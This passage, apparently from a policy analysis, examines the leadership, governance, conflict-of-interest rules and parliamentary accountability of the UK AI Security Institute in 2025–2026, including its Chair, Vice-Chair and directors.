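In August 2025, Oliver Ilott, the founding Director, moved to a DSIT post one level above the institute. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director that autumn. The institute confirmed the change only after a journalist asked about it, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

The institute continued its safety research under Beaumont. By June 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, had interpreted his appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety, which was a reasonable guess given his background.

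Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, after about eleven months. De Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser, has a more political and commercial background. He was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and later started a company that switched people to cheaper energy deals. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he took a part-time civil service job at DSIT in March 2026, helping to attract technology investment and advising on AI policy. DSIT did not tell journalists his hours, pay or grade, or whether it had advertised the post, so the government's silence about Leung's terms is not unusual.

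Under the June advert, the appointee is expected, but not required, to stay at least three years. If de Zoete stays that long, he will have served longer than either of his predecessors.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had less stable leadership. Chris Fall resigned as its head in July 2026 after only three months, without a public explanation, according to Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. Britain had advertised for a new Director before the interim one left. Hogarth has been Chair throughout, which gives the institute some continuity.

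### Why the Chair has little formal power

People with executive authority can instruct staff and spend the budget, and they have to answer for the results. Non-executives ask questions and give advice, but they don't run the organisation.

Non-executives can still be powerful if they sit on a board with legal powers. ARIA, the research funding agency that Matt Clifford chaired, has such a board because Parliament set it up through a 2022 Act. The board of a body like this typically approves its strategy and holds the chief executive to account. Ministers usually need new legislation to change the body's purpose.

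The institute has no founding Act and, as far as is known, no board of this kind. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's homepage still described it as "a directorate", a division of a government department, and nothing suggests that it gained separate legal status when it moved to the OPMC. Its Director works under more senior officials, who work for ministers, and the Chair has no obvious place in that hierarchy.

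Ministers renamed the institute in 2025, a change DSIT (2025) called a "reset", and moved it to the OPMC. Neither decision needed an Act of Parliament or, as far as the public record shows, the Chair's agreement. Ministers also set the budget.

In May 2024, the institute's External Advisory Board included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and the deputy national security adviser, Matt Collins, according to AISI. A Director would have good reason to heed them, but the board's name suggests that it could only advise. The November list of leaders does not mention the board, and it may no longer meet.

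The institute has worked fairly freely even without a statute. Irving found that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because good results persuaded people to give the institute more freedom. Ministers could take that freedom back, so the institute needs support near the top of government. A well-connected Chair or Vice-Chair can help secure that support without any formal power.

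### What Hogarth has done as Chair

Hogarth's record is the best evidence of what such a post involves, and his role has changed a lot since 2023. At first he was almost a chief executive. At what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, he promised to measure progress by his researchers' combined years of experience, which rose from three to 50 within eleven weeks and later reached 150.

This measures recruitment, which was most of the job at that point, rather than results. Hogarth writes in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that the team had also built a network of 11 partner organisations and was helping to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol.

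He has been less visible in running the institute since it got a Director. He wrote its progress report in May 2024, but other leaders signed the review of its first year and the 2026 letter to Burnham.

Hogarth still speaks in public, and he can say things that a Director can't, because serving civil servants are not supposed to criticise government decisions publicly. For example, he warned that Burnham's reorganisation could drive officials away. The reorganisation went ahead, so he evidently could not block it.

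Hogarth's early influence owed much to Sunak's support and to the fact that he had an organisation to build. Leung has neither advantage as Vice-Chair, but she knows the institute's staff and tests much better than Hogarth could have when he started.

### A working role or a title

Leung seems to be the institute's first Vice-Chair. The AISI team page from March 2025 listed Hogarth as Chair but no deputy. The nearest precedent is Clifford, who became vice chair of the earlier taskforce's Expert Advisory Board in 2023. He also chaired ARIA at the time and was helping to prepare the Bletchley summit. The UK government presented his appointment as a way to coordinate its AI projects. Leung's two posts could link the institute and the AI Taskforce in the same way.

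The government may therefore have created the post for her, either to have her do a particular job or to keep a link with an expert who was leaving. The second explanation has more support. She was giving up full-time work for personal reasons, and the Cabinet Office promised only that she would continue to give advice. No speech, letter or report in her name as Vice-Chair seems to have appeared between October and early December.

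Other experts made similar arrangements in 2026. Irving moved to California for family reasons and to start a non-profit research organisation, but said he would stay with the institute "in an advisory capacity". Paul Christiano left his post as CAISI's head of safety, which he had held since 2024, but still advises the agency, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Few people have this expertise, so it makes sense for governments to keep part of an expert's time when they cannot keep all of it.

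There is also some evidence that Leung's role is a working one. The institute lists her among its leaders but not Irving, although both agreed to continue as advisers. Her lack of public activity over two months is only weak evidence against this, because advice to ministers and officials is usually private.

Leung is probably a part-time adviser with good access. That could be especially useful while the institute lists no CTO, Chief Scientist or Chief Research Officer, since she could help choose new scientific leaders and point out weaknesses in planned tests. But nothing published gives her the power to order a test, hire anyone or stop the release of a report.

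### Outside work and financial interests

The Cabinet Office disclosed Leung's Hoover fellowship in the notice of her appointment. It did not say whether the fellowship is paid, what she will work on there or whether the government attached any conditions.

The rules depend on whether she is still a civil servant, which the notice does not make clear. She probably was one until September, because her CTO post was inside a department and Trendall describes de Zoete's time as the Prime Minister's adviser as a civil service posting. If she still is, the Civil Service Management Code requires her to get permission for any outside work that might affect her official job, and to declare shares and other business interests she could benefit through her position.

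If she has left the civil service and become an outside appointee, the terms of her appointment would probably impose similar duties. The Business Appointment Rules could also apply. They let the government ask former officials to delay starting a new job, or to avoid lobbying the government, for up to two years after they leave.

Former ministers go through a similar check. When Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic, the committee that reviewed the job considered his dealings with AI companies as Prime Minister. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in the hope of getting the role, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

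The rules on shares matter more for people who join the institute from AI companies than for those who leave to work at one, because these companies often pay staff partly in shares. The institute's website mentions that Leung worked at OpenAI and Mudigonda at Google DeepMind, but it does not list any leader's financial interests. Officials normally declare these to their department rather than to the public, so their absence from the website is not evidence of an undeclared interest.

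According to his official biography, de Zoete sits on the board of Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials, and holds visiting fellowships at the Oxford Martin School and Oxford's business school. The biography also says that he has invested in over a hundred start-ups, but does not name them. There is no evidence that any of these has caused a conflict with his work at the institute.

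Leung's fellowship is fairly ordinary compared with other leaders' outside roles. Summerfield also runs a laboratory at Oxford, and GovAI still listed Leung as an affiliate in May 2026, while she held both of her full-time posts. Christiano's position in the United States is more unusual, because he advises CAISI while sitting on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee. The British institute's website mentions no comparable role for any of its leaders at a company whose models the institute tests.

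A department's approval may not prevent objections, as Clifford found in September 2026. He joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America, and planned to remain chair of ARIA, which buys Anthropic's technology. The department responsible for ARIA had reviewed the arrangement, and he had agreed to stay out of any business where a conflict could arise. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, still called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest.

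Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody has accused him of doing anything improper. Onwurah still asked to see the department's assessments to learn how it had decided that the safeguards were enough.

The Hoover Institution does not make the models that the institute tests, so Leung's fellowship is much less of a concern. The government could still avoid a similar argument by publishing any conditions it has set. A condition on confidential information would probably be the most useful, since she may know about unreleased models and the institute's secret tests.

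### Answering to Parliament

Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute because it is part of a government department. Committees of MPs can also ask to speak to its staff directly, but the institute was slow to respond when one committee asked.

In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. Nearly two months later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that the institute had not confirmed the request until that week, and had offered a date in the party conference recess, when the committee's members would be away. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

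In his letter of 7 September, Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and a meeting while Parliament was sitting. He sent a copy to Narayan. It is unclear whether the committee's meeting took place.

The institute had a partial excuse, since the request came in the month that Burnham closed DSIT and the institute changed directors in August. Still, finding a meeting date should not have taken two months, particularly for an organisation whose job is to inform government about a fast-moving technology.

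MPs did hear from the institute indirectly. In September it published a letter saying that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express reported. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham read parts of its warning about AI to the Liaison Committee, to which Byrne belongs as the chair of another committee. This was a poor substitute for questioning the people who wrote the letter.
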